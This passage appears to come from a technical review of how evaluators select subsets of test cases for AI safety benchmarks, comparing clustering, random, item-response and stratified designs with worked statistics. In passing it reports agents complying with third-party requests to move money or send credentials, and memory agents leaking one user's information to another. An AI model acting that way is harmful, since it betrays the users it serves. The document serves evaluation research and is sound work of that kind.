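Some methods combine grouping with a preference for extremes. In *k-Maxoids Clustering*, Bauckhage and Sifa (2015) define the *maxoid* of a set as the member with the largest average squared distance to the others. Their algorithm starts with random representatives and assigns every case to the nearest one. It then replaces each representative with the member of its group that is farthest from the representatives of the other groups, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the pool of 102 cases, starting with representatives 2 and 7 leads to representatives 0 and 20.

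In *K-Maxoids Clustering*, Hoffmann compares k-means and k-maxoids using a year of hourly data on weather and electricity demand. The eight typical days chosen by k-means left out the coldest days, while k-maxoids kept more extreme highs and lows.

However, such representatives are poor stand-ins for their groups. Bauckhage and Sifa sorted 22,000 players of the video game Battlefield 3 into seven groups by their use of vehicles. The representative of the largest group, which held 90% of all players, had spent 982 hours flying jets. Weighting each representative by the size of its group would put the average for all players above 880 hours. The extreme players worked well for Bauckhage and Sifa's purpose, which was to find distinctive profiles that game developers could interpret. But the same weighting could give a badly wrong estimate of harm.

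Shang, Apley and Mehrotra (2023), in *Diversity Subsampling*, seek even coverage by random selection instead. They estimate how densely the cases lie around each point and draw cases with probability inversely proportional to that density. For the first draw, the probability of selecting case $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{1/\hat f(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}1/\hat f(x_j)}$$

where $\hat f(x_i)$ is the estimated density at that case. Later draws follow the same rule among the cases that remain, and the program updates the densities from time to time as sparse areas run out of cases.

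The randomness is an advantage for safety testing because every case has some chance of selection, including a severe case in a crowded area, and an evaluator can derive sampling weights from those chances. The updates make the exact inclusion probabilities hard to calculate, but selecting a subset requires no test runs. The evaluator can estimate the probabilities by repeating the selection many thousands of times and counting how often each case is selected. The standard farthest-point algorithm with a fixed start selects the same cases every time, so each case's inclusion probability is either 0 or 1, and no sampling weight can account for the cases it never selects.

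Shang and colleagues also describe a version for goals other than even coverage, which multiplies each $1/\hat f(x_i)$ by a chosen target value. An evaluator could set that value to predicted harm plus a positive constant, which would favour cases with high predicted harm and still give every other case some chance of selection. Without the constant, a case with a predicted harm of zero could never be selected.

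Letting the program draw the same case more than once is risky because density estimates tend to be too low around isolated points, which makes those points far too likely to be drawn. In one demonstration, 100 draws from 3,000 points produced only 14 different points, and three of them accounted for 61 of the draws. An evaluator who wants repeated runs because the system's answers vary should therefore choose distinct cases first and decide separately how often to run each one.

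### What counts as distance

All these methods depend on how the evaluator measures distance, and small choices can decide which cases seem unusual. Camus and colleagues rescaled wave height and the time between waves to a range of 0 to 1, because otherwise the feature with the largest numbers would have dominated the distance. They measured direction around a circle, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree counted as nearly the same.

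If one feature is the length of a prompt in characters and another is predicted harm between 0 and 1, farthest-point selection will in effect select on length alone. Rescaling length to run from 0 to 1 helps, but a single prompt of 50,000 characters would put all prompts below 1,000 characters in the bottom 2% of that scale. Adding features also reduces the influence of each one. With 20 features that each run from 0 to 1, predicted harm can contribute at most 1 to a squared distance of up to 20.

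Multiplying predicted harm by five would raise its maximum contribution to 25, more than the other 19 features combined. The selection would then spread across the scale of predicted harm, including both ends, so it would use some runs on the cases that look safest.

Embeddings give the evaluator less control, because no single number in them represents severity. The results can also depend on which embedding is used. In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) selected subsets of four benchmarks with six embedding models and compared the resulting rankings of 66 language models with the rankings on the full benchmarks. The ranking was noticeably different (a rank correlation below 0.95) in 12.5% of the set-ups with the best embedding and 24.3% with the worst.

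Kjorvezir and colleagues connect pairs of prompts in a graph and look for the largest set in which no two prompts are connected. By their definition, two prompts are connected when the distance between them is above a threshold, so the selected prompts must all be close to one another, although the paper presents them as a diverse subset without redundancy. The subset sizes fit this reading. The average subset shrank from 593 prompts to 70 as the threshold was lowered from a distance that covered 95% of pairs to one that covered only 10%. If the graph had connected close pairs instead, lowering the threshold would have produced larger subsets.

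This difference affects whether rare cases are selected. In the graph as defined, an isolated prompt is connected to almost all the others, so it will rarely be selected. If the graph connected close pairs instead, a prompt with no close neighbours would always be in the largest set. In either form, the method does not measure harm. Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that heavily reduced subsets may omit rare but important prompts, and that safety-critical evaluations should not sacrifice these edge cases for even coverage. They also recommend publishing the embedding, distance measure and threshold before any model is tested, since someone could otherwise pick the combination that favours a particular model.

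*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving systems in simulated traffic, describes each scenario with a few hand-chosen attributes instead of an embedding. The attributes are the tested car's manoeuvre and, for each other road user, its manoeuvre and its position relative to the tested car. The distance between two scenarios is the number of attributes in which they differ. Chang and colleagues used farthest-point selection to choose 100 scenarios from each of two collections, one of 1,616 scenarios with two other vehicles and one of 3,232 that also include a pedestrian.

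Every scenario in the larger collection differs from a selected one in at most two of seven attributes, but the selection could still miss dangerous scenarios. Only two attributes describe another road user, so a scenario in which a car behind goes straight on could count as covering one in which a car from a conflicting lane turns left across the road. Some dangers, such as a car ahead suddenly braking as hard as it can, have no attribute at all.

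Chang and colleagues point out that the selected scenarios do not capture extreme cases, so they added 27 near-accident scenarios based on collision reports from California. They tested two driving systems, one that follows fixed rules and one trained by trial and error. For each scenario, a search program tried 30 combinations of details such as speed and braking force. Each run received a score from 0 (the car broke no traffic rule) to 1 (it broke all of them), with more important rules counting for more.

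| Driving system | Pedestrians or cyclists | Average score, selected scenarios | Average score, near-accidents | Highest score, selected scenarios | Highest score, near-accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No | 0.127 | 0.470 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| Trained | No | 0.134 | 0.252 | 0.995 | 0.979 |
| Fixed rules | Yes | 0.124 | 0.265 | 0.979 | 0.658 |
| Trained | Yes | 0.161 | 0.105 | 0.933 | 0.657 |

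On average, the near-accidents led to worse driving in three of the four comparisons, but the worst single runs in the selected scenarios were about as bad as those in the near-accidents, or worse. This is partly because there were 200 selected scenarios and 27 near-accidents, which gave the search program over seven times as many attempts. The search may also explain much of this result, since it looked for failures within each scenario after farthest-point selection had chosen it. Chang and colleagues did not compare the selected scenarios with 200 random ones, so the results don't show how much the spread of the selection helped to find the worst runs.

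## Does a subset that preserves scores or rankings also preserve severe failures?

Most studies of subset selection check whether a subset gives systems the same scores as the full benchmark, or ranks them in the same order. Rare severe failures hardly affect either check. In the pool of 10,000, a method that always left out the ten severe cases could estimate the failure rate at 4.9% instead of 5% but miss two thirds of the harm.

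### How closely small subsets match full scores

*Random Is Almost Enough?* compares selection methods on 70 benchmarks, using subsets that contain 2% to 50% of each benchmark's cases. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a system's score on the subset and its score on the full benchmark. Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and the newer ZipBench choose cases by clustering. BestRand is the paper's own method.

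| Method | 44 text benchmarks, all sizes | 10 agent benchmarks, all sizes | Text, 2% subset | Text, 20% subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 6.52 | 8.26 | 7.68 | 6.41 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 6.27 | 7.45 | 2.26 |
| Random | 3.47 | 6.14 | 7.37 | 2.11 |
| ZipBench | 3.23 | 6.01 | 6.48 | 2.02 |
| BestRand | 2.92 | 5.43 | 6.27 | 1.73 |

Random subsets were slightly more accurate on average than tinyBenchmarks and slightly less accurate than ZipBench. Anchor Points was off by 4.7 points even when it used half of each text benchmark, while random subsets of that size were off by about 1 point.

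The comparison puts the clustering methods at a disadvantage because they could learn from the results of only five earlier models, while Polo and colleagues had results from about 300. When *Random Is Almost Enough?* repeated the test with hundreds or thousands of earlier models, the methods that learn from past results improved, and BestRand was only about as accurate as the best of them.

With BestRand, the evaluator first draws four times as many cases as the budget allows and runs five earlier models, the *probes*, on all of them. The evaluator then draws 128 random subsets of the budgeted size from these cases and keeps the one on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages on the larger set. The evaluator runs the new systems only on that subset.

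### Why a few random draws err badly

A random subset may happen to be easier or harder than the pool. If systems tend to fail the same cases, an easy subset raises all their scores at once. The average error across $M$ systems, with its sign, is the *common shift*, and *Random Is Almost Enough?* gives its standard deviation as

$$s=c\,\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}},\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}$$

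Here $k$ is the size of the subset, $N$ is the size of the pool, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one system's results across cases, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the results of two systems. The mean absolute error can't be smaller than the size of the common shift, so the chance that it exceeds a threshold $t$ is at least about $2\Phi(-t/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

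For a subset of 200 from 10,000 cases and systems with a 95% pass rate, $c\sigma$ is about 1.5 percentage points. If 100 such systems failed unrelated cases, their errors would mostly cancel and $s$ would be about 0.15 points. With a correlation of 0.5, $s$ is about 1.1 points, and testing more systems barely reduces it. The mean absolute error is then most often about 0.9 points, but it exceeds 2 points in at least 6% of draws. The paper calls random selection almost enough because most draws are good but a few are bad for every system at once. An equal shift in all systems' scores doesn't change their ranking, so a subset can rank systems well and still give them all the wrong scores.

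BestRand reduces the shift by rejecting draws that look too easy or too hard for the probes. It roughly halved the risk of a large error compared with random selection, tinyBenchmarks and ZipBench. But it doesn't make the subset more likely to include severe cases that the probes passed. In the pool of 10,000, such a case has an 8% chance of being among the 800 that the probes run. If it is, it then has about a 25% chance of being chosen for the subset. Its overall chance of selection is therefore about 2%, the same as in a random draw.

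Giving the probes harm scores instead of passes and failures would make this worse. Suppose an earlier system failed severely on the same ten cases, and the evaluator looks for the subset of 200 whose mean harm for that system is closest to the full 0.149. Any subset with a severe case has a mean harm of at least 0.5, while a subset without one has a mean of around 0.05. The subset without a severe case is always closer to 0.149, so the search would reject every subset that contains one.

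Averages over many draws are also a poor guide to how far off a single draw can be. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, measured this for coding agents whose developers rerun a benchmark after each change. They used six runs of one agent, OpenHands, with different models and settings, and built 1,000 test suites of 250 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified. For each suite, they chose subsets using earlier runs, tested them on later ones, and repeated every random selection 500 times. The table shows the largest error, in percentage points, that a subset made on any later run.

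| Selection | Subset | Typical draw | 95th-percentile draw | Worst of 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 20.2 | 33.0 | 47.2 |
| Random within groups by past passes | 5% | 14.4 | 23.8 | 34.6 |
| Random | 10% | 13.8 | 22.4 | 32.1 |
| Random within groups by past passes | 10% | 9.6 | 15.9 | 22.9 |
| Random | 30% | 7.0 | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| Random within groups by past passes | 30% | 4.9 | 8.0 | 11.4 |

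The second method is a form of *stratified* selection, which divides the pool into groups, or *strata*, and draws some cases from each. Each group here contains tasks that the agent had previously passed equally often. In one bad draw, the agent passed all 12 selected tasks in a run where it passed 43% of the full suite.

These errors are so large partly because the subsets are tiny. For a system that passes half its tasks, the formula above gives a standard deviation of 14 points with 12 of 250 tasks. The error depends far more on the number of cases than on the percentage selected, so an evaluator with 200 of 10,000 cases (2%) would expect smaller errors than one with 12 of 250 (about 5%).

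Ayyad and colleagues then replaced the random draw within each group by turning the record of the agent's steps on each task into an embedding and picking the tasks closest to the centre of their group. This selection is not random, and its largest error at 5% was 12.9 points, which is modestly better than a typical random draw and much better than an unlucky one. In the case where all 12 randomly drawn tasks passed, the tasks picked by this method gave a pass rate of 42%.

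But the most typical tasks are poorly suited to finding rare failures. Ayyad and colleagues warn that their method may miss unusual failures that a new kind of agent introduces, and suggest a version that reserves 10% of the subset for the most unusual tasks. When they tested this version across different agents with 30% subsets, its average error was about 13% higher than that of random draws within groups. All their measures concern the pass rate, so the results don't show whether the unusual tasks uncovered more unusual failures.

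### What selection for ranking leaves out

To rank two systems, an evaluator needs cases on which their results differ. Suppose 100 earlier systems have run a case. If 50 passed and 50 failed, the case separates 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs. If only one failed, it separates 99 pairs, or 2%. A case that every system passed separates no pairs, no matter how much harm a failure on it would cause.

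Ndzomga's filter keeps tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) report in *MemRiskBench* that, in Ndzomga's study of eight agent benchmarks, rankings on the filtered tasks had a correlation of about 0.94 with the full rankings. That is a good result for a leaderboard, but the filter is a problem for safety testing because it removes cases at both ends of the scale. It drops a case that only one system in a hundred fails, as well as an attack that succeeds against nearly every system.

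The filter can help when existing systems split fairly evenly between passing and failing the severe cases. If earlier systems failed 5% of the pool on average, at most about 1,670 of the 10,000 cases can have failure rates of 30% or more. Suppose half of the earlier systems failed each of the ten severe cases. The filter would keep all ten, and a random draw of 200 from the remaining cases would have at least a 72% chance of including one or more of them, compared with 18% for a draw from the whole pool. If 80% of earlier systems had passed each of the ten cases, the filter would remove them all.

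Item response theory leads to a softer version of the same preference. In its simplest form, the information that a case gives about a system's ability is

$$I=\alpha^2 p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the system passes and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the case separates strong systems from weak ones. For a given $\alpha$, a case with a pass probability of 50% gives about 25 times as much information as one with 99%, and 250 times as much as one with 99.9%.

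In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues applied this approach to widely used safety benchmarks. Running these in full would take roughly 100,000 responses, most of which help little with ranking. An adaptive method, which chooses each case based on the model's earlier answers, reduced the number of responses by at least 80% on benchmarks where a rank correlation above 0.9 was attainable. On AIR-Bench 2024, it reduced the number by up to 99.7%, and a fixed subset that evaluators can reuse for every model reduced it by up to 99.0%. In a pool of 10,000 cases, these maximum reductions would leave 30 and 100 cases, respectively.

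Adaptive methods arguably suit safety testing better than a fixed filter does. On many safety benchmarks, nearly all models score close to the maximum, and only the cases that a few models fail still distinguish them. Spagliardi and colleagues found that their ability estimates could separate models whose raw scores were bunched near the maximum. An adaptive method would also give a strong system cases that it has a real chance of failing, so it should find more failures per run than a random draw. But it is likely to find severe failures only if they occur on cases that it rates as difficult. It would almost never select a request that looks easy and that every earlier model handled safely.

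### A selector meant to keep the risks

Jiang and colleagues looked for a subset that preserves risks as well as rankings. Their benchmark tests agents that carry memories from one session to the next. It has 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks: relying on outdated facts, mishandling conflicting facts, revealing one user's information to another, using a memory the user has revoked, and forgetting a constraint. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, score each episode. The researchers ran five small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared ways to choose 24 of the 120 episodes.

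Their selector adds one episode at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the sum of three scores: the correlation with the full ranking, the share of risk types covered, and the share of "high-risk" models detected.

| Method | Rank correlation | Failure coverage | Risk types covered | High-risk models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.733 | 0.201 | 0.942 | 0.600 |
| Stratified by risk type | 0.698 | 0.178 | 1.000 | 0.345 |
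| Difficulty | 0.821 | 0.316 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.975 | 0.289 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clustering, all features | 0.962 | 0.289 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Clustering, features from the agent's log | 0.975 | 0.316 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Selector by Jiang and colleagues | 0.975 | 0.316 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Stratified subsets included every risk type but usually failed to identify the high-risk models. This suggests that covering every category is not enough, but the details make the evidence much weaker than it looks.

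A model counts as high-risk if its pass rate is one of the two lowest of the five. Two models are therefore always labelled high-risk, however safe or dangerous the group is, and the label does not reflect severity. By the published pass counts, Llama-3.2-3B is in the bottom two with 78 passes, just behind Qwen2.5-3B with 81. The model with the fewest passes, Qwen2.5-1.5B, obeyed all 24 constraints, while the one with the most, Phi-3.5-mini, broke three. Someone who cared mainly about broken constraints would want to detect a different model.

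A failure in this benchmark is not always harmful, either. The default scoring counts a refusal to act as a failure, even in episodes about leaked information, where refusing is the safe choice. The abstract describes a model with 78% average accuracy that leaks data in 4% of episodes, but the only 4% figure in the results is the share of leakage episodes that Qwen2.5-1.5B passed. It failed the other 96%, and some of those failures may have been refusals.

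The stratified subsets' detection rate of 0.345 is puzzling. Picking two of the five models at random would find 40% of the high-risk ones on average, so the subsets did worse than chance even though they ranked the models in roughly the right order. They also did worse than random subsets, and there is no obvious reason why drawing about five episodes from each type should hurt. According to the text, they missed at least one high-risk model in half of the draws, but the published interval, from 0 to 0.5, implies that this happened in nearly all draws. The result needs to be replicated before it can count as evidence against stratification.

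Simpler methods also do about as well as the new selector. Picking the episodes on which the models disagree most gives the same rank correlation, risk coverage and detection rate, with slightly lower failure coverage. Clustering on the agent's log matches the selector on all four measures in the table. But Jiang and colleagues write in the text that this method loses half of the high-risk models, and they conclude that clustering alone can't detect risk. If the table is right, that conclusion is wrong. They also found that removing the disagreement feature cut the rank correlation to 0.308, while removing any other feature changed nothing. So the selector relies mainly on disagreement between models, which selection for ranking already uses.

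The failure coverage of 0.316 means that the subset omits more than two thirds of the full benchmark's failures. This may be unavoidable, since three different methods reach exactly 0.316, which is probably close to the most that 24 episodes can cover. Random subsets cover about 20%, their share of the episodes. A perfect risk coverage score still guarantees little about how many failures a subset keeps, because a single episode is enough to cover a type.

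Jiang and colleagues also chose a subset without using Qwen2.5-1.5B, then tested that model on it. Twenty of the subset's 24 episodes were of the conflicting-facts type, and the other four types had one episode each. Risk coverage was still perfect, and the model scored 81.2% on the subset and 77.5% on the full benchmark. One episode is enough to notice a model that fails 23 of 24 leakage episodes. But three of the other models broke the constraint in only two of 24 episodes, and a single randomly chosen episode would have a 92% chance of missing that. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and present the test only as a check of the concept.

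Ndzomga's filter would leave even fewer episodes for some risks here. It keeps only episodes with a pass rate between 30% and 70%, which with five models means that two or three of them pass. The five models broke constraints nine times in total, so at most four of the 24 constraint episodes can have the two or more failures that the filter requires. The filter would remove the other 20 or more because at most one model failed each. It would also remove at least ten leakage episodes because at most one model passed each.

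### Estimation and discovery on the same models

A fairer test scores each method separately on estimating the average and on finding failures. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* does this for models that detect whether two pieces of code do the same thing, detect security vulnerabilities, or classify maintenance problems in code. The study covers 17 fine-tuned models, 13 selection strategies and seven features that might predict errors, with 30 repetitions and a main budget of 200 test cases.

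Four of the features measure how uncertain the model is. One of them, DeepGini, is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities the model gives the possible answers. For two answers, it is 0.5 when each has a probability of 50%, and 0.02 when the probabilities are 99% and 1%. The other three features measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation.

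Uncertainty worked well for finding failures early, but distance from the training examples was more reliable for estimating accuracy. An evaluator who chose a feature because it gave good estimates might therefore end up with one that is worse at finding failures. The results also varied a lot between tasks and models, as one might expect given that failures are much rarer in some settings. One model was right on 99% of about 415,000 pairs of code fragments, so 200 random pairs would contain only about two errors. Another model was wrong on more than half of the vulnerability cases.

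Earlier work on image classifiers generally found that methods good at estimating the failure rate were worse at finding failures, and vice versa. On code models, the study found no systematic trade-off for strategies from survey statistics. Several of these give likely failures a higher chance of selection, then correct for this by giving each failure found less weight in the estimate. They can therefore target failures without overestimating the failure rate.

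All errors count equally in this study, so it does not show which strategy finds severe ones. Selecting tests by uncertainty may even delay finding them, because the top of Wang's severity scale was a confident fabrication, and a method that tests the least confident answers first would reach such an error last.

### Fewer tests within each case

An evaluator could also reduce the work by keeping every case but checking each one less thoroughly, but this makes systems look better than they are. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 581 tasks from the programming-contest site Codeforces. In each task, an AI agent has to turn a problem written in plain English into a formal specification, a precise logical statement of which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. A verifier program can then prove that code meets the specification, but if the specification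 is wrong, the code may still not solve the original problem.

A specification passes only if it gives the right verdict on every test. Suppose the problem is to find where a number first occurs in a sorted list. A faulty specification might require each number in the list to be larger than the one before. It would fail only on tests where a valid list contains a repeated number, so it would pass if the evaluator dropped those tests.

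Agarwal and colleagues found that measured success fell steadily as they added more tests and more varied ones. Some tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had written to break one another's solutions, and these exposed faults that the official tests missed. A language model used as a judge, in place of running the tests, missed 26% of the failures.

Running only a subset of tests can greatly inflate the measured success rate. Suppose a system correctly solves 60% of its tasks, each task has 100 tests, and every faulty answer fails exactly one of them. If the evaluator keeps 20 random tests per task, each faulty answer has an 80% chance of passing, and the measured success rate rises to 92%. Faults that are harder to trigger are more likely to be missed. If every faulty answer instead fails five of the 100 tests, the measured rate is about 73%, which is still above the true 60%.

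Dropping whole cases at random can raise or lower a score, and the errors average out over many draws, but dropping tests within a case can only turn failures into passes. Reweighting the case cannot correct this, because its recorded result is wrong. The same problem arises when an agent must avoid several forbidden actions to pass a safety case. An evaluator who checks for fewer of those actions to save money will overstate the agent's safety.

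### When the earlier results come from older systems

Many of these methods learn from systems that have already run the whole pool and are then applied to a new system. In one test, *Random Is Almost Enough?* built subsets using older models and applied them to newer ones. Random subsets had an average error of 2.01 points, compared with 2.15 for ZipBench, 2.27 for tinyBenchmarks and 8.23 for Anchor Points. The methods that fit past results also did worse than random when the new models came from different families, or were much stronger or weaker than the old ones. For ZipBench and tinyBenchmarks the differences were small, but random did better every time. BestRand, which uses older models only to choose between random draws, had an error of 1.73 points.

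Ayyad and colleagues had better results with history. Grouping tasks by past passes cut the typical error on later runs by about a third when the model changed, and by about 40% when the whole agent changed. This worked even though pass rates had changed a lot. On the hardest suites, an early run solved 10% of the tasks and a later model solved 42%, but tasks that had been relatively hard mostly stayed so. Drawing tasks at random within groups also gives every task some chance of selection, so outdated history makes the estimate less precise but doesn't exclude any task. They recommend using at least three past full runs, or only the two or three most recent ones if full runs are infrequent. They expect a team to do a new full run after a major change to the agent.

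Average difficulty may carry over from old systems to new ones, but the old systems' results contain no examples of a new kind of severe failure. Suppose the old systems all passed the same 6,000 of the 10,000 cases, and the new system fails severely on ten of those 6,000. The old pass/fail results are the same for those ten cases as for the other 5,990, so they can't be used to pick out the ten.

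| Selection of 200 cases | Chance of selecting each severe case | Chance of selecting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2% | 18% |
| BestRand | about 2% | about 18% |
| Random within groups by past passes | 2% | 18% |
| K-means on earlier results | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Only cases with past pass rates of 30–70% | 0% | 0% |

The third method gives the 6,000 cases their proportional share of 120 places, so each keeps its 2% chance of being selected. K-means selects only one of the 6,000 because their past results are identical. None of the five methods improves on a random draw, because the old results don't distinguish the ten cases from the other 5,990. To do better, the evaluator needs information beyond those results, such as what the system could do in each case if it went wrong.

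## How can part of the budget be reserved for likely severe cases?

An evaluator who can tell beforehand which cases might go badly wrong can reserve runs for them, usually by stratified selection with strata based on expected severity instead of past passes. The evaluator fixes the number of runs in each stratum and draws cases at random within it. Every case therefore has a known chance of selection, and a selected case's sampling weight is the size of its stratum divided by the number of runs there. With these weights, the estimate for the pool is unbiased however unevenly the evaluator divides the budget, provided each stratum gets at least one run. Two is a better minimum, because the evaluator can't estimate how much results vary within a stratum from a single result.

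### Judging severity before a run

The most direct clue to a case's likely severity is the action at stake. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) used a fixed lookup table to sort actions into three tiers. The lowest tier contains reversible changes that affect only the user, such as saving a draft. The middle tier contains deletions and messages to other people, and the highest contains making payments and sending passwords.

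In one study, 16 models acted as agents in simulated apps where someone other than the user asked for a change to the task. On average, the agents complied in 45.9% of runs when the change was reversible and in 44.8% when it moved money or credentials. These severity tiers indicated how much harm a failure would do but did little to predict how likely it was, so a screen for severe failures has to combine harm and likelihood.

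A tool's name is too coarse a guide to how severe a failure could be. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades each tool call together with its arguments, so a narrow search and a very broad one can fall into different tiers. Its rules were set before the test runs, so the results could not influence the tiers. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an action by whether the user can undo it, whether it affects anyone else, and whether it gives another party lasting access. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) orders twelve classes of action, from those without side effects to those that extend what the agent can do.

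These scales are for grading actions, but the evaluator has to grade test cases before knowing what the system will do. A cautious evaluator can grade each case by the worst action that its tools and permissions allow. This fails when the record of permissions is wrong, as in the Anthropic evaluations that had internet access by mistake.

A hazard category, such as fraud or privacy, is easier to assign, but one category can cover very different harms. A privacy failure might reveal a first name or a full medical record. In the review by Yu and colleagues, some benchmarks justified their severity levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The others relied on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no reason.

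A surrogate's score can also help estimate how likely a failure is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest gives each item a selection probability that rises with its number of views and its risk score, instead of forming strata. A small constant added to the score keeps every item selectable. In three policy areas, using the score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 at the same labelling budget.

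### Minimum quotas for harm types

A *quota* is a minimum number of runs for one type of harm. Without quotas, a type with few cases in the pool may get very few runs. *ICAT* (2026), a test of how well video-generating models predict physical dangers, has 909 cases in seven hazard categories. The largest, heat and fire, has 291 cases, and the smallest, lasers and radiation, has 27. A subset of 200 cases with the same proportions would include about 64 on heat and fire and 6 on lasers and radiation. *ICAT* notes that the category sizes reflect its source material and design choices, not the frequency of real incidents, so there is no safety reason to keep those proportions.

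Quotas use up a budget quickly, since ten runs for each of 20 harm types would take all 200 runs. Ten runs per type are also too few to find severe failures reliably. If 5% of the cases of one type fail severely, ten cases chosen at random from a large group have a 60% chance of including none of them. Equal quotas ensure that the evaluator looks at every type, but finding severe failures may require larger quotas for the types that could do the most harm.

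### Four ways to spend 200 runs

Suppose a screen flags 500 of the 10,000 cases in the running example. The flagged cases contain 8 severe failures and 192 mild ones, and the 9,500 unflagged cases contain 2 severe and 298 mild. A flagged case is 76 times as likely to be severe as an unflagged one, although only 1.6% of flagged cases are severe.

The table compares four designs. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated number of severe cases in the pool. The true number is 10.

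| Design | Flagged runs | Unflagged runs | Severe cases found on average | Chance of finding any | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | about 10 | about 190 | 0.2 | 18% | 22 |
| Even split | 100 | 100 | 1.6 | 84% | 15 |
| Variance-minimising split | 63 | 137 | 1.0 | 67% | 14 |
| Flagged cases only | 200 | 0 | 3.2 | 98% | no estimate for the pool |

With an even split, the evaluator runs a fifth of the flagged cases and about 1% of the others. Since 8 of the severe failures are among the flagged cases and 2 are among the others, the evaluator finds an average of 8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.01, or about 1.6.

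To estimate the number in the pool, the evaluator multiplies the severe cases found in each stratum by their sampling weight and adds the results. The variance of this estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat K)=\sum_h N_h^2S_h^2\left(\frac{1}{n_h}-\frac{1}{N_h}\right),\qquad S_h^2=\frac{N_h}{N_h-1}\,p_h(1-p_h)$$

where stratum $h$ has $N_h$ cases, $n_h$ runs and a share $p_h$ of severe cases. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, give the same formula for an average instead of a count. Here $N_h^2S_h^2$ is about 3,944 for the flagged cases and 18,998 for the unflagged ones. With 100 runs in each, the two strata add 32 and 188 to the variance. The total is about 220, and its square root is 14.8. For the random draw, the whole pool is one stratum with $N^2S^2$ of about 99,910, which gives a variance of 490 and a standard deviation of 22.1.

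### Neyman's rule

The third design follows *Neyman allocation*, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) credits to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It minimises the variance for a fixed number of runs $n$ by giving each stratum runs in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

$$n_h=n\,\frac{N_hS_h}{\sum_j N_jS_j}$$

When failures are rare, $S_h$ is close to $\sqrt{p_h}$. The number of runs in each stratum is then proportional to $N_h\sqrt{p_h}$, which equals $\sqrt{N_hK_h}$ if the stratum contains $K_h$ severe cases. This is $\sqrt{500 \times 8}$, or about 63, for the flagged cases and $\sqrt{9{,}500 \times 2}$, or about 138, for the others. These add up to about 200, the total budget, so they are almost exactly the numbers of runs.

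Because of the square root, a flagged case is only about nine times as likely to be selected, even though it is 76 times as likely to be severe. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the rates, which the evaluator has to guess beforehand. Guessing that flagged cases are 30 times as likely to be severe would lead to 45 flagged runs, and guessing 150 times would lead to 78, but the standard deviation stays at about 14 either way.

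The best split also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For mean harm, with severe failures scored 100 and mild ones 1, the rule gives 62 flagged runs, almost the same as before, because the severe cases cause nearly all the variation. For the failure rate, it gives only 26. An evaluator who chose the split to best estimate the failure rate would find 0.45 severe cases on average instead of 1.0.

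### What discovery costs in precision

If the only goal is to find severe cases, the evaluator should run only flagged cases. But that leaves 95% of the pool untested, so the evaluator could estimate how many severe cases the screen caught, with a standard deviation of 3.4, but not how many it missed.

Estimation requires using most of the runs on unflagged cases, even though only two of those cases are severe failures. Under Neyman's split, the unflagged cases still account for 71% of the variance because each unflagged run represents 69 cases, while each flagged run represents only 8.

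Between these extremes, the evaluator can find many more severe cases while losing little precision. Moving 37 runs from the unflagged to the flagged cases turns Neyman's split into the even split, which yields over 50% more severe cases and raises the standard deviation by only 7%. The evaluator could also run 160 flagged and 40 unflagged cases and find about 2.6 severe cases, compared with 0.2 in a random draw, with the same standard deviation of 22. With that split, though, a single severe failure among the 40 unflagged runs would add almost 240 to the estimate, a jump that the standard deviation doesn't make obvious.

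None of these estimates is precise. A standard deviation of 14 is larger than the true number of severe cases. Neyman's split is still a large improvement over a random draw, which would need about 500 runs to match it.

### Running every case in a stratum

If the evaluator runs every case in a stratum, $n_h$ equals $N_h$ and that stratum's term in the variance formula is zero. The evaluator then counts the stratum's severe cases instead of estimating their number, and each case has a sampling weight of 1. A budget of 200 cannot cover all 500 flagged cases, so the evaluator needs to judge more precisely which ones matter most.

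Suppose 40 of the flagged cases give the system a chance to do something irreversible, and these include six of the eight severe ones. The evaluator could run all 40, then 60 of the other 460 flagged cases and 100 of the unflagged ones. This design finds 6.3 severe cases on average, about six times as many as Neyman's split between two strata, and its standard deviation is also about 14. Better information about severity therefore reduces the trade-off between finding severe cases and estimating precisely more than any new division of the runs between the same two strata.

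### When the judgement is wrong

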